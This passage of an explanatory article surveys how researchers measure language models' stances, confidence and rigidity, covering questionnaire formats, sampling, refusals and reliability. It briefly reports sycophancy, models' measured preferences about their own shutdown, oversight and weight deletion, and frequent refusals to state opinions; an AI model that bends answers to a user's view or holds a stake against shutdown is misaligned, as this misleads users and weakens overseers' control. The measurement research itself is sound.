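# Measuring what a language model believes: stance, confidence and rigidity scales and their validity

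## What a belief score for a language model is supposed to measure

Language models are programs that continue text, and researchers now use the vocabulary of opinion polling to describe what a model believes, how sure it is, and how easily it changes its mind. They measure these by giving the model questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people, or by scoring text the model has written. Both methods come from psychometrics, the study of how to measure attitudes and traits with tests. Both also rely on the assumption that there is someone answering whose opinion stays roughly the same from one question to the next, which psychometricians could usually take for granted when testing people.

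Suppose a researcher shows a model the statement "City centres should be closed to private cars" and asks for a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Psychologists call a statement with an ordered scale like this a Likert item. If a person answered 4, most of us would readily conclude that they somewhat favour closing city centres to cars. If the model answers 4, it is less clear what the answer reflects. It could result from the exact wording, the order of the options, or a random draw among several likely answers. It could also reflect the polite assistant that a company trained the model to play, or some lasting feature of the model that would show up in other settings too.

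### How a model produces its 4

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. For the car statement, let the invented model give these probabilities to the five answers:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
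| Probability (invented) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

If the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), the researcher records a 4 every time. If it samples tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the 4 comes up in half the runs, and about one run in eight gives an answer on the disagreeing side. The average over many runs is 3.66. A setting called temperature, T, controls how far sampling strays from the most likely token. Each probability p becomes p^(1/T), and the results are rescaled to total 1. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while T = 0.5 raises the share of the 4 from 50% to 74%. So a reported answer of 4 may have been nearly certain or had only an even chance of appearing, depending on settings that many readers never see. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared greedy and sampled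 answers to the same social survey and found that the two methods led to different conclusions about how closely a model's values resemble those of a country's population.

The type of model also matters. Developers first train a base model, which only predicts text. It might continue the car statement with a newspaper column or the next survey item. Developers then train it further on example dialogues and ratings of its replies, until it follows instructions and answers as an assistant. Researchers normally give questionnaires to these instruction-tuned models.

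A model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone supplies it as text. A person who has just agreed with closing city centres to cars may remember this when asked about parking charges and try to be consistent, but a model asked about parking in a fresh conversation has no earlier answer to be consistent with. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, put each item to the model separately so that earlier items could not influence later answers, while Libovický ran the whole questionnaire in a single conversation to see how consistent the answers were with one another.

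### History of the practice

In 2022 Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, two psychological tests of personality and values. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues published OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn from American opinion polls, and compared the probabilities that models gave to the options with the American public's answers. Libovický lists 25 studies of this kind from 2023 onwards. In 22 of them the model had to give a categorical answer, such as an option or a score, and seven seem to have recorded a single sampled answer per question. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports that *The Economist* has since put the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models.

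### Three readings of the score

**A stored state.** On this reading, something inside the network represents the claim and causes the 4. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) warn that storing information is not enough for belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs about it. They grant that models have internal states that represent the world, but argue that a state is a belief only if it is supposed to be true. An office clerk who daydreams about running a restaurant kitchen has made no mistake, but one who really believes it has a faulty belief, however pleasant. The purpose of a base model's internal states is to predict text, and a false representation that predicts the text well serves that purpose perfectly. Hence, they argue, base models do not in general have beliefs. Further training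 can change this where human raters reward truthful answers, since truth then becomes part of the states' purpose. They acknowledge a gap in this argument, because raters reward what they take to be true, which may be false.

The gap is much wider for the car statement. Raters can reward a model for placing Paris in France, but they have no agreed truth to reward on whether cities should shut out cars, and they may well reward tact instead. Even if the argument succeeds for facts, it gives little reason to expect that an answer about policy reflects a stored belief.

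If the score measures a **disposition**, the 4 means that across many situations the model speaks and acts as if closing city centres to cars were a good idea, whatever is going on inside it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a definition of this sort, in which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel counts a being with only some of the usual dispositions as a borderline case of belief. There may be no correct score for a model like that.

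Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the disposition reading into a test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and forecasting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For every case they asked sixteen questions, three about how likely the event was and thirteen that called for a decision. Several of the decision questions posed the same problem in different words. Suppose a bet wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the bet is worth taking when 2p − (1 − p) > 0, which means p is above one third. A model should make the same choices if it is told to act when the probability is above 33.3%, or to treat a missed case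 as twice as bad as a false alarm.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. For each yes-or-no decision they fitted

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). The condition on β means that a higher z always makes a yes likelier. They estimated z from one group of answers and predicted the others. For highly capable models the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Weaker models did much worse, and the dress of the problem moved their choices: they often demanded a higher probability before acting when the prompt called the action a bet.

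That is good evidence that something belief-like organises the answers of strong models, at least where there is a fact of the matter, as there was in all three settings. The car statement has no correct answer that everybody would accept, so the result may not carry over to it.

**The view of a character.** In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) recall a model that, when asked what made it anxious, wrote about public speaking, a racing heart and sweating palms, though it has no body. It is natural to say that the model was writing as a person with stage fright, and perhaps the 4 is also a character's answer. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) gave an early version of this idea, treating what chatbots say as make-believe. More recently, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposed that a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to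 predict text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the researcher has measured the Assistant's views.

People also disagree about whether such a character can have beliefs of its own. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) use the term "illusionists" for those who think it cannot and who regard the character as a projection in the user's mind.

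The readings differ when the researcher rewords the statement, tells the model to play a lobbyist for motorists, or asks it to advise a town council instead of giving it the questionnaire.

| Reading | New wording, same meaning | New persona: the lobbyist | New task: advice to the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored state | Answers stay near 4, give or take some noise | The written answer may drop to 1 while the state stays as it was | The advice leans towards closure if the task draws on the state |
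| Disposition | Answers stay near 4; if they scatter, there is no general disposition to report | If answers and advice all turn against closure, the disposition belongs to the model together with its prompt | The advice leans towards closure; if it does not, the score was wrong |
| Character | Answers stay near 4 unless the wording suggests a different speaker | Answers move to the lobbyist's view, along with many related ones | The advice follows whichever character the task calls up |

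Rewording the question is the easiest of these checks but the least informative about which reading is right, since all of them predict a steady 4. If the persona is changed to a lobbyist, an answer of 1 is also consistent with every reading. Showing that the model still had a pro-closure state while playing the lobbyist would require looking inside the network. Even then, Berger and Dung argue, a model that plays a believer may represent the believer's view, and it is not obvious how to tell this from a view of its own. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that, in practice, models readily respond to a description of a situation by playing along, so an experimenter who means to change what a model believes may change only its role.

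One proposed way to decide whether views belong to the model or only to a character it plays is to ask how consistently the model keeps that character. Berger and Dung take this idea from the philosopher David Chalmers. If a model never dropped a character, in any conversation or under any pressure, calling the character a role would predict nothing more about the model's behaviour than calling the views its own. At least for anyone who defines belief by behaviour, there would then be no difference between the two. It remains an open question how consistently a model must keep a character for the character's views to count as its own.

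The same test also raises the question of whose belief is being measured. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that we talk to something bound to a single conversation thread, rather than to the model in the abstract. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each run of reasoning. Differences between the runs accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to the same case. Two conversations with the same model can therefore produce different probabilities even when the persona and evidence are the same. A score averaged over many conversations describes the model's tendency, but may not describe any particular conversation.

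### Whether there is a belief to measure

Some philosophers would reject the attempt to measure a model's beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls those who deny models a mental life deflationists and those who grant them one inflationists. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a deflationist argument that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions are behind them, and that a language model cannot plausibly have the right kind of intentions. If they are right, the model's answer of 4 asserts nothing about cars or cities.

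By contrast, Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish between the internal representations and the dispositions to act that a believer should have. They focus mostly on representations, and respond to objections such as the claim that a system given only text cannot understand prompts about the outside world.

Chalmers offers researchers a way to use a questionnaire without first settling whether a model has real beliefs. A system has a *quasi-belief* that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under some appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. The term leaves open whether the system really believes p. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in this functional sense, and most measurement work needs nothing stronger. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right and nobody means anything by the 4, it could still be informative, as a barometer reading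 is.

One objection is that the term applies too easily. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned its users' remarks back into questions. ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet the difference between it and a modern model does not seem to be one of degree. The objection is fair against anyone who treats quasi-beliefs as evidence of a mind. It matters less for measurement, because an attribution of quasi-belief can still be wrong. If the invented model's answer swung from 2 to 5 with each rewording, and its advice to councils swung independently, no view about cars would predict what it did next. The model would then have no quasi-belief on the subject, and a table that gave it a 4 would be mistaken.

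There is some reason to judge a confidence score by whether it matches a fact about the model. According to *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), scientists who report how confident a model is generally mean it literally. They support their figures with experiments, which would make little sense if the model had no actual level of confidence to measure.

### Stance, confidence and rigidity

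How strongly a model believes something can refer to three quantities, which can vary separately. *Stance* is the side a response takes on a statement and how far it leans that way. *Confidence* is how sure the model is, or says it is, that a claim is true. Philosophers express degree of belief as a *credence*, a number from 0 to 1. Hofweber and colleagues propose computing a model's credence from the probabilities it gives to answers such as "yes" and "no". *Rigidity* is how little a position changes when there is good reason to change it.

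One person may mildly favour closing the city centre, because the benefits look small, and be quite sure of that view. Another may think closure urgent but admit that the traffic figures behind this view are guesswork. On the five-point scale, the first person might answer 4 and the second 5, or the second might also answer 4 because of doubt about the figures. A 4 could therefore mean either mild support or strong support combined with doubt.

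*If a Medium Can Speak to Ghosts* (Heemskerk, 2025) puts stance and rigidity on separate axes because what someone believes is different from how willing they are to reconsider it. For example, someone who believes in ghosts but would gladly hear that the cold spot on the stairs is a draught is more open-minded than someone who is certain there are no ghosts and refuses to look at any report to the contrary.

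Some evidence from humans supports measuring stance and rigidity separately. Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over matter?*, surveyed 300 people and sorted them statistically into 165 with high belief in science and low belief in the paranormal, and 135 with the reverse. The groups did not differ significantly in dogmatism (p = 0.071) or in the wish for quick, definite answers (p = 0.496). The dogmatism result is close enough to the usual cut-off of 0.05 that a small difference may exist, and across the whole sample dogmatism rose slightly with belief in science. The dogmatism scale also measures general habits of mind, with items such as "There is a single correct way to do most things", rather than what would change a person's mind about ghosts. So the study supports the modest point that a person's rigidity cannot be inferred from which side they take.

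Confidence and rigidity are easier to confuse. Hofweber and colleagues write that the closer a credence is to 1, the harder the belief is to give up. This is true even of a model that updates correctly on evidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.90 that closing a city centre to cars cuts air pollution there, and then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is false (all numbers are invented). By the rules of probability, its odds should fall from 9:1 to 9:4, a credence of 0.69. A model that starts at 0.99 should fall only from 99:1 to 99:4, a credence of 0.96. The second model moves much less but is no more rigid, because both move as far as the evidence warrants. A model that stayed at 0.90 after seeing this evidence would be rigid.

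A model's score can also change when the user has given no reason for it to. If the invented model goes from 4 to 2 because the user writes "I hate this idea", that shift towards the user's expressed view is sycophancy and should not count as open-mindedness.

### Reliability and validity

Psychometricians judge a score by its reliability and validity. *Reliability* is whether repeating the measurement, or using an equivalent form of it, gives the same result. *Validity* is whether the score measures what it is said to measure. Jung and colleagues note that high reliability is necessary for high validity but not sufficient.

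A belief score needs to be reliable because noise weakens its correlation with anything else. In classical test theory, that correlation cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.49 can therefore correlate at most 0.7 with behaviour, even if its questions cover exactly the right thing.

The car statement, again with invented numbers, shows why reliability is not sufficient. The researcher rewords it twenty times and gets a 4 nineteen times, which is excellent reliability. She then asks the same model to advise ten town councils that are considering closure, and in eight cases it recommends letting the cars stay. The nineteen 4s are not due to chance, but they may come from a habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire puts forward, in which case "City centres should stay open to private cars" would get a 4 too. They may also come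 from a character the model adopts when a prompt looks like a survey. Either cause would produce the same 4 however many times she reworded the statement, so repeating the questionnaire would make her surer of the score but no better able to predict what the model would advise the councils.

The score in the example lacked *predictive validity*, which means it did not match what the model does in ordinary tasks. Some papers, including one by Jung and colleagues, call this ecological validity. In their tests of sexism, racism and morality, the models' answers mostly stayed the same when the wording changed slightly, but the scores did not match how the same models behaved when they wrote reference letters, recommended neighbourhoods or gave advice.

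## Asking the question and recording an answer

Anyone who puts the car statement to a model has to decide whether the model picks from a list or writes freely, sees one question or a whole questionnaire, answers once or forty times, and explains itself before answering or not. Each decision can change the score, and published studies differ in these choices.

### Forced choice or open answer

In a forced choice, the model must pick one of the listed options. Researchers like the format because the answers need no interpretation and are easy to compare across models. Many have used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian one. Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*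 (2025) defends this format as a practical basis for large comparisons, but acknowledges that it loses the detail of a free answer.

Critics objected early on that the forced-choice format produces opinions the model would not otherwise give. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor asked GPT-3.5 for its views on 62 statements. It declined to answer 33 and answered 24 directly, but it gave opinions much more often when the prompt forced it to pick an option.

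In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this objection experimentally. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass Test to models, and in 10 of them the prompt pushed the model to choose an option. When they listed the options without pushing the models to choose, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and a fifth did so for only one of the 62 statements. The most compliant, a small Mistral model, gave valid answers 75.8% of the time. The researchers argue that if a model takes a side only when pushed, that side is a poor basis for conclusions about the model.

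The wording used to force an answer also mattered. The Llama 2 models answered when told to pick an option, but not when they were also told that the user would otherwise lose their job. Two versions of GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of the prompts.

Röttger and colleagues then asked two models to write about each statement, for instance in a blog post, and to take a clear side. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and the Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any statement, so a general tendency to agree in multiple choice, or to disagree in free text, is at least as likely an explanation as the models holding different political views in each format.

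Later work has not settled how large the effect is. *GYROval* (2026) lists studies with conflicting findings about its direction, and one that found answers fairly consistent across formats. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) had models assess government actions that restrict a right, either with a number from 1 to 5 or in a paragraph that a judge model scored on the same scale. The two formats gave similar results for Qwen 2.5 72B and quite different ones for Llama 3.3 70B. So there is no standard correction for converting forced answers into open ones.

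The case for open answers is that people rarely give chatbots questionnaires. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) adds that open questions can reveal views that a fixed list of options omits. According to MediaPost, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also criticized multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass for covering little of everyday use. *IssueBench* (2025) replaces the questionnaire with requests for writing help. It combines 3,916 templates, taken from real conversations, with 212 issues in three framings each to make about 2.49 million prompts. The drawback of all such methods is that a person or a judge model has to turn the text into a score.

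A forced answer can still be useful. A town council that uses a model to sort proposals into "approve" and "reject" also forces the model to choose, and will want to know which way it leans. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used both a five-point scale, for comparison, and open text, because it is closer to ordinary use. If the two formats give different answers about the car statement, the researcher has learned that the rating of 4 is a product of the questionnaire format.

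### One question at a time or the whole questionnaire

In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) describe software that can ask each survey question in a fresh conversation, ask the questions one after another in the same conversation, or put them all in a single prompt. They tested the three methods with ten models, which played 7,530 respondents to an American survey and rated their warmth towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100.

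For Llama 3.3 70B, a single prompt brought the spread of answers within each subgroup about 8% closer to that of the real respondents than fresh conversations did, but it barely changed the error for individual respondents. The single prompt took about an hour and a half, compared with nearly three and a half hours for fresh conversations and nine and a half for one long conversation. The results for small models were mixed.

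Part of the improvement came from questions influencing one another. When Llama 3.3 70B could see the other questions and its own earlier answers, its ratings of gays and lesbians moved towards the middle of the scale, as the human ratings did. This helps when simulating human respondents, but it is a problem when measuring the model's stance on one statement, because the score depends on the rest of the questionnaire. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by sending each statement in a separate call.

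Asking each question in a separate call is the safer default for a stance score. A single conversation suits studies of how a model's answers relate to one another, such as Libovický's.

### Token probabilities or the written answer

The researcher can also skip the written answer and read the probabilities the model gives to "1", "2", "3", "4" and "5" as its next token. One pass through the model gives the whole distribution. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this suited base models, which followed instructions so poorly that their written continuations were hard to interpret. An instruction-tuned model can write a readable answer, but it may begin with "Sure" or "As an AI", in which case the first-token probabilities are a poor guide to the answer.

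*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on 414 opinion questions. The option with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Refusals explained only some of the mismatches. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method chose C for the largest model about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under strict instructions and no sample. These models date from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models, but the first-token method can still fail whenever a reply does not begin with the answer.

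Rescaling the probabilities to total 1 can also hide how often the model gives no number. Suppose the invented model puts 0.01, 0.06, 0.14, 0.30 and 0.09 on the five digits. These total 0.60, and the other 0.40 goes to openings such as "As an AI". After rescaling, they become 0.02, 0.10, 0.23, 0.50 and 0.15. The model then appears to answer every time, although two in five of its replies may contain no number. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) guards against this by excluding any case in which the valid answers among the five most likely tokens total less than 0.90. It also checks that a "2" is not the first digit of "20", which matters on longer scales.

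A third method is to ask the model to write out a percentage for each option. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares these stated distributions with token probabilities and finds that they can disagree even about which answer is most likely. In experiments on four human surveys, reported in *Survey Response Generation* (2025), Kreutner and colleagues found that stated distributions matched the respondents significantly better than a plain forced choice on three, while first-token probabilities did much worse on two. They advise against using token probabilities to simulate surveys. The paper cautions that the results may not carry over to studies of a model's own alignment. A model that estimates how many Americans would choose each answer is describing Americans, and its own stance could be quite different.

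The written answer is a better starting point for a stance score than token probabilities, because it is what a user would see. Researchers can use token probabilities instead to save compute once they have checked that the two agree.

### One answer or many samples

Suppose the researcher asks for a bare number and samples 40 replies to the car statement, each in a fresh conversation (invented numbers again):

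| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies out of 40 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 6 |

The mean is (2×2 + 8×3 + 24×4 + 6×5) / 40 = 154 / 40 = 3.85. The standard deviation is 0.74, which gives a standard error of the mean of 0.74 / √40, or about 0.12, and a 95% interval of roughly 3.6 to 4.1.

Greedy decoding would have given a 4, which is close to the mean, but a quarter of the replies did not agree with the statement. A model that answered 4 all forty times would also score 4 under greedy decoding. A model that gave 21 fours and 19 twos would score 4 as well, because 4 is narrowly its most likely answer, although its mean would be 3.05. Greedy decoding takes little compute and is repeatable, but it gives all three models the same score.

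The answer probabilities given earlier for the invented model imply a long-run mean of 3.66, and the mean of forty draws could easily differ from that by chance, as 3.85 does. Libovický found that comparisons of average answers needed about 100 samples to become stable, and comparisons of whole distributions needed several hundred. Most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

Asking a model the same question more times helps less when it keeps giving the same answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer opinion questions as various Americans, and asked 50 times for each combination of person and question. In 57% of the combinations, it gave the same answer every time.

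A narrow spread of answers, even fifty identical ones, does not by itself show that a model is confident, because it may reflect how the model was trained to respond. When Jang and colleagues repeatedly asked one model for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it said 42 in 78% of calls, which we would not call a belief. They trace much of the repetition to training. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released the model from every stage of training, the gap between the requested distribution and the one the model produced widened at each stage from base model to finished assistant.

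### A bare number or reasoning first

Some researchers ask the model for only a number, while others ask it to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). Libovický tested both prompts with both greedy decoding and sampling. Four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. The sampled runs used a temperature of 0.7 and drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

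Libovický rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, squared the difference between the model's answer and the human average on each question, and averaged the squares. Suppose a population averages 3.4 on the car statement, which rescales to 0.60. The invented model's mean of 3.85 becomes 0.71, a squared distance of 0.013. Its greedy answer of 4 becomes 0.75, a squared distance of 0.023. Greedy decoding therefore nearly doubles the same model's apparent distance from the population.

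The real distances from American respondents were as follows:

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the distance between American and British respondents was 0.009, and the largest distance between any two countries, Germany and Iran, was 0.069. With reasoning, the Mistral model was about as close to Americans as one Western country is to another when its answers were sampled, but more than twice as far from them as Germans are from Iranians under greedy decoding. On a ten-point scale, the typical gap grew from about 1.3 points with sampling to 3.9 with greedy decoding.

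Sampling brought every model closer, with or without reasoning. Reasoning combined with sampling helped three models and hurt EuroLLM, while reasoning with greedy decoding made Mistral and Qwen much worse. This is probably because a greedy run follows a single argument to its number, whereas sampling averages over many arguments.

A model can match people's average answer to each question without matching how strongly their answers are correlated. Suppose 50 of 100 people favour closing the city centre and 50 favour higher parking charges, but only 32 favour both. The correlation between the two views is then 0.28. A model that favours both policies in 50 of 100 runs and neither in the other 50 has the same average on each question, but the correlation between its answers is 1.

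Libovický measured how strongly answers to different questions go together by treating each run of the questionnaire as a respondent and computing the correlation between every pair of questions. The correlation norm, based on the square root of the sum of the squared correlations, summarises the results in one number. It was about 1.66 for people and 2.80 for the Mistral model with reasoning and sampling. The model's answers were therefore much more strongly correlated than people's, even though this set-up matched American averages best.

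A norm close to the human one also doesn't guarantee that the same questions are correlated as in people's answers. LLaMA 3 scored 1.70 with reasoning and sampling, so its answers were about as strongly correlated as people's, but the correlations were between different questions. When Libovický compared them with the American ones pair by pair, the distance was 1.29, while distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

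Reasoning might still be useful if it made a model's opinions steadier. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, tested this by asking ten models questions on 20 topics. Each model answered every question five times under each of three prompts, which told it to answer directly, to reason first, or to reconsider after seeing its own reasoning.

They placed answers on a scale from −1 to 1 and defined reliability as 1 minus half the average difference between pairs of answers to the same question. By this formula, the forty answers to the car statement have a reliability of 0.81. Real models were more reliable, averaging 0.92 for direct answers, but the average fell to 0.90 with reasoning and 0.88 after reconsidering. Reasoning lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, by at most 0.04. The largest drop after reconsidering was from 0.92 to 0.82, in a small Llama model.

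Reasoning did not reliably make the answers more moderate either. On an index of how far answers lie from neutral, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

These were mostly ordinary models following an instruction to reason, and other evidence points the other way. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that reasoning narrowed the spread of answers to a simulated consumer survey and made them match people's answers less closely. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), a reasoning model rated the likelihood of various statements 30 times each and typically gave the same rating every time. Reasoning can therefore make answers more or less repetitive, depending on the model and the task, so we can't assume that it steadies opinions. A better argument for having models reason before they answer is that assistants usually explain themselves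 when people ask them about contested questions.

### Refusals and "I have no opinions"

Some replies contain no usable answer. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid replies from their unforced test. In 95, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. But 63 of the 100 set out arguments on both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 refused to answer. Counting every reply that begins "As an AI" as a refusal will therefore misclassify some replies that take a side.

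The researcher must decide separately how to count real refusals. Suppose she makes 50 calls about the car statement and gets the 40 answers above plus 10 refusals. The mean stays at 3.85 if she drops the refusals, and falls to 184 / 50 = 3.68 if she counts each one as a neutral 3. She could also report that the model answered 80% of the time, with a mean of 3.85 when it did. This third option is the most informative, because a refusal, unlike a neutral answer, is not a position on the statement.

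Kour and colleagues distinguished refusals from neutral answers in their reliability score by giving refusals the value 0.5i, where i is the square root of −1. On a graph, this puts a refusal half a unit above neutral, equally far from agreement and disagreement. A model that alternates between refusing and answering "neutral" therefore gets a lower reliability score, as it should. However, they counted refusals as 0 in their index of distance from neutral. *PoliticsBench* (2026) also gives 0 for either a refusal or no stance on its scale of commitment. This is reasonable for measuring how strongly a reply commits to a side, but the score doesn't show whether the model refused or answered without taking a stance.

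Dropping refusals is riskiest in comparisons, because refusals do not occur at random. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a finding that Google's Bard refused 90% of queries about Putin in Russian. An average over the remaining 10% would be a poor measure of how the chatbot treats the subject in that language.

### How much of the score comes from the instrument

A format for asking and scoring a question is an instrument in the psychometric sense. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) tested how much the instrument matters compared with the model by keeping the models and topics fixed and changing only the format. The study measured models' preferences about their own treatment rather than their political opinions, and its 15 outcomes included shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations.

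Hung put these to eight models in five formats, with five repeats. In one format the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted that choice. In two others, Hung offered the model points at a rising cost, described either in numbers or in words, and recorded the cost at which it stopped accepting. In the fifth, Hung asked the model directly how much of one outcome was worth how much of another.

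Hung then split up the variation in how models ranked the outcomes. The part specific to a model that held across formats had a variance of 0.0279, and the part that changed with the format had a variance of 0.1963. The format-dependent share was therefore 87.6% of their sum. In 200 simulated studies where the format made no difference, this share averaged 28% and never exceeded 44%.

The same figures show how to improve the measurement. The proportion of variance in a model's ranking that a new set of formats and repeats would reproduce is

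G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/f + 0.3279/(f·r)),

where f is the number of formats, r is the number of repeats per format, and 0.3279 is the variance between repeats. One format asked once gives 0.05. Five formats with five repeats give 0.35. Doubling the repeats raises this only to 0.38, but doubling the formats raises it to 0.52. To reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats.

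The new formats would also have to be really different. Choosing between outcomes and predicting that choice gave results that correlated at 0.99, and the two formats with rising costs correlated at 0.86. Between these two families, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.29. Hung acknowledges that scoring one scale in the wrong direction could explain the negative figure, but not the general lack of agreement.

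The 87.6% comes from only five of the eight models, because the other three had too many missing answers. Claude, for instance, refused 18.4% of the time and answered exactly zero to every scored question about exchange rates. The formats may also disagree partly because they measure different things. The penalty at which a model stops collecting points may not measure the same thing as its choice between two outcomes.

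Not every topic depended so heavily on the format. With the same five formats and five repeats, the corresponding coefficient was 0.89 for human oversight and zero for the deletion of a model's weights. The researcher therefore cannot apply Hung's overall percentage to the car statement. To find out how much of the 4 comes from the five-point scale, the researcher would have to put the question to several models in several formats.

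## Checking whether the answer survives new wording and order

The researcher has put the car statement to the model in only one way, even though she used a five-point scale and a fresh conversation for every call. She could have written "Private cars should be kept out of city centres", listed "strongly agree" first, or asked in Spanish. If the 4 describes the model, most of these changes should make little difference. To check, she changes one thing at a time, asks again, and records how many answers stay the same and how far the average moves.

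### Which changes should leave the answer alone

| Change | Example | What a steady stance predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and layout | "City centres shoud be closed to private cars" | Same answer |
| Paraphrase | "Private cars should be kept out of city centres" | Same answer, if the new wording is no stronger or weaker |
| Option order | "Strongly agree" comes first | Same answer |
| Labels | A to E instead of 1 to 5 | Same answer |
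| Number of points | Four options, none of them neutral | Same side, but neutral answers have to go somewhere |
| Negation | "City centres should not be closed to private cars" | Mirror image: a 4 becomes a 2 |
| Translation | The statement in Spanish | Same answer, unless the language suggests other cities or another speaker |

A person needs to check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, because otherwise a changed answer could be a sensible response to a changed question. For example, "Private cars should be banned from city centres" sounds harsher than the original, and someone who accepts closing city centres to cars might reasonably reject it. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, used a model to write their paraphrases and acknowledge that the meaning may have changed.

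The choice of words on the scale also affects the answer. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) put World Values Survey questions to models and found that the models consistently preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important", and gave "rather important" little weight regardless of its meaning in context.

Changing the number of points gives the model different choices. With four points and no neutral option, the eight replies of 3 to the car statement would have to move to one side. To compare scales of different lengths, the researcher can convert each mean to run from 0 to 1, as Libovický did:

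converted mean = (mean − 1) / (number of points − 1).

Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a mean of 3.85 on a five-point scale becomes 0.71 and a mean of 3.1 on a four-point scale becomes 0.70, so the two results would agree. Results from real models often agree less well. Rupprecht and colleagues found that the larger models they tested moved towards the centre when the scale had a middle option, and that nearly all models reproduced their answers less often on longer scales. In pilot tests for *Measuring the Machine*, ten-point scales gave such unstable results that the study merged the ten points into two categories, positive and negative.

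### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, score each question by the share of prompt versions that produce its most common answer:

C = (number of versions giving the most common answer) / (number of versions with a valid answer).

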